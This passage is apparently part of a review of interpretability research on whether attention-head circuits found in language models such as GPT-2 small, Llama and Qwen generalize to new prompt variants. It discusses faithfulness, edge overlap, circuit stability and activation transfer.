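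They generated 200 prompts of each type and compared GPT-2 small with the original 26-head circuit, using mean ablation for everything outside it.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still favours Mary on DoubleIO prompts, with odds of about 8 to 1 at the average logit difference, so the algorithm doesn't fully describe what the model does. The circuit does better than the model because of the ablation, not because it generalises successfully.

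In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the heads that detect repetition. The test ablates the corresponding path from the second "Mary", so the circuit cannot detect that Mary also occurs twice. It suppresses John and gets the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to John.

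Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit needed 10 extra edges from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit needed 20. The original circuit had 110 edges, so the edge overlaps were 0.92 and 0.85. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. So the heads carried over, but the original connections were incomplete and the original algorithm was wrong for these inputs.

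The study doesn't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Part of the explanation is that two other S-Inhibition Heads strongly favour John even in the full model. The model does better when Mary comes first, and an early head (L2H2) attends mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which name the model suppresses. If they are right, ablating it should reduce the difference in performance between the two name orders.

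Rai and colleagues later tested IOI variants with a similar extra sentence, a third person, passive voice, swapped name order, or letters instead of names, and found less generality. Each entry below is the number of pairs of variants.

| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

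The difficulty of the prompts may explain some of the failures in GPT-2 small, which gave the right answer on only 68% of the prompts with an extra sentence and 61% of those with a third person. It can't explain the failures in Llama, which gave the right answer on 100% of the prompts in every variant.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Nainani and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter, while Rai and colleagues tested whether the top 5% of edges from one variant reproduce the model's behaviour on another. A model can reuse every head and still fail the second test. The second test also counts a transfer as a failure only if the circuit scores too low, so a circuit that scores too high, such as one with a faithfulness of 2.59, would pass.

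### Do changes in a circuit predict failures?

A model that uses different parts for different versions of a task may also perform worse on some of them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tests this by computing the rank correlation between the edge scores for two versions of a task. A correlation of 1 means the edges have the same order of importance in both. The comparison uses every edge's score, so it doesn't require a cut-off for which edges belong to a circuit.

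Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the lengths of the two numbers, each one to eight digits, and used EAP-IG to score the edges of Gemma 2 2B on each subtask. Grouping subtasks whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. Since the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum, Sun took this as a sign that the model hadn't fully learned addition. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, measured on 1,000 problems per subtask.

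The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form a single family, and most of the splits happen between 0.58 and 0.79. The correlation also can't predict which of two subtasks the model will do worse on. In this case, the model tended to do better when the first number was longer.

A second experiment tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on expressions such as "not (True)". Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" never changes its value, but the edge rankings changed significantly and performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value. The rankings changed there too, but performance stayed about the same. A different circuit is therefore a warning sign only if we know from the task that the change in the input shouldn't matter.

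It would also help to know the correlation between two samples of the same subtask. In the word-copying experiments, circuits from the same frequency band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, so a low correlation between two subtasks could be partly sampling error. For one task, judging whether statements about sport are plausible, Sun randomly divided the dataset into five parts. Asking two larger models to reason step by step made the circuits from these parts more similar. As Sun acknowledges, random parts of one dataset aren't different subtasks, so this comparison measures how much circuits vary between samples of the same task.

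### Moving an activation to another prompt

A stricter test of generality is to move a component's activation into a prompt with a different request. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studies attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, dates, times and properties of digits. It distinguishes four findings about a head: ablating it harms the task, its activation contains decodable information about the task, restoring the activation on the same prompt repairs the harm, and moving the activation to another prompt transfers the computation.

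In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to time calculations by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other kind of task. For the leading head, restoring its own activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied its activation from a prompt that adds times into one that subtracts them. This carried something from one prompt to the other, but apparently not the choice to add. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise in a control where both prompts asked for the same calculation.

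Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer. The method can detect some transfers, since adding a known task vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. But the same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, so the negative results may partly reflect how hard it is to override an explicit instruction. With only 25 prompts per task, they also can't rule out small effects.

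A head whose activation fails to transfer could still be important on other prompts. It could matter on every time calculation and still have an activation that is useful only in its own context. Quirke's result is evidence against the claim that such a head stores the instruction to add. An average effect from ablation can still be valid, because it doesn't depend on what the activation represents.

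### Coverage or an understood algorithm

Researchers have two main grounds for extending a finding to new inputs. They may have tested it on a random sample of the inputs they want it to cover, or they may understand the algorithm well enough to predict when a component will matter.

A sample can cover several kinds of input without any theory of the mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts equally with prompts about which object is in which box. The circuit found on this mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts. A circuit found only on addition scored −0.17 on the box prompts, and one found only on the box prompts scored 0.12 on addition. The model seems to handle the two tasks differently, since 28% of the mixture circuit's edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. Good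 coverage therefore justifies a claim about performance on that mixture, but not a claim that there is one mechanism.

Coverage applies only to the population of inputs sampled. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses; under the second, the parentheses must also be properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, some models followed the first rule and others the second. A few used only the first symbol, a shortcut they didn't rely on for strings like the training data. Testing the models' answers on more strings like the training data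 would not have revealed these differences.

Ablation on ordinary strings was also a poor guide, since its effects there correlated only weakly with its effects on the unusual strings. Attention patterns were a better guide. A model with heads that tracked nesting errors on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the unusual ones. But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the rule, so a pattern can predict behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Li and colleagues also learned which patterns were predictive by comparing hundreds of models, which a researcher with one large language model can't do.

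*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to causal explanations. The researchers predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks including symbol manipulation, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar kinds of input, predictions based on features with a known causal role were better than predictions that ignored causal roles. The two papers don't contradict each other, since one is about predicting which rule a model has learned and the other is about predicting whether its answers are correct.

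An algorithm has to make predictions that could be wrong. The IOI algorithm did, and adding three words to a prompt showed that it was incomplete, even though its discoverers had measured the model's performance on 100,000 prompts. For ordinary text, I would therefore trust results from a random sample of that text more than an algorithm tested only on its original templates. But no sample can rule out exceptions, so unless researchers can run every input, a claim about all inputs needs an algorithm that they have checked against the network's weights.

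Reweighting needs a sample to estimate the group averages and some understanding of why the effect varies to choose the groups. After DoubleIO, for example, we know to check how many names are repeated in a new text as well as whether the right name comes first. A small random sample from the target population can then test the choice of groups. If reweighting predicts an average of 0.09 and patching 200 random inputs gives 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03, the researcher has probably missed an effect modifier.
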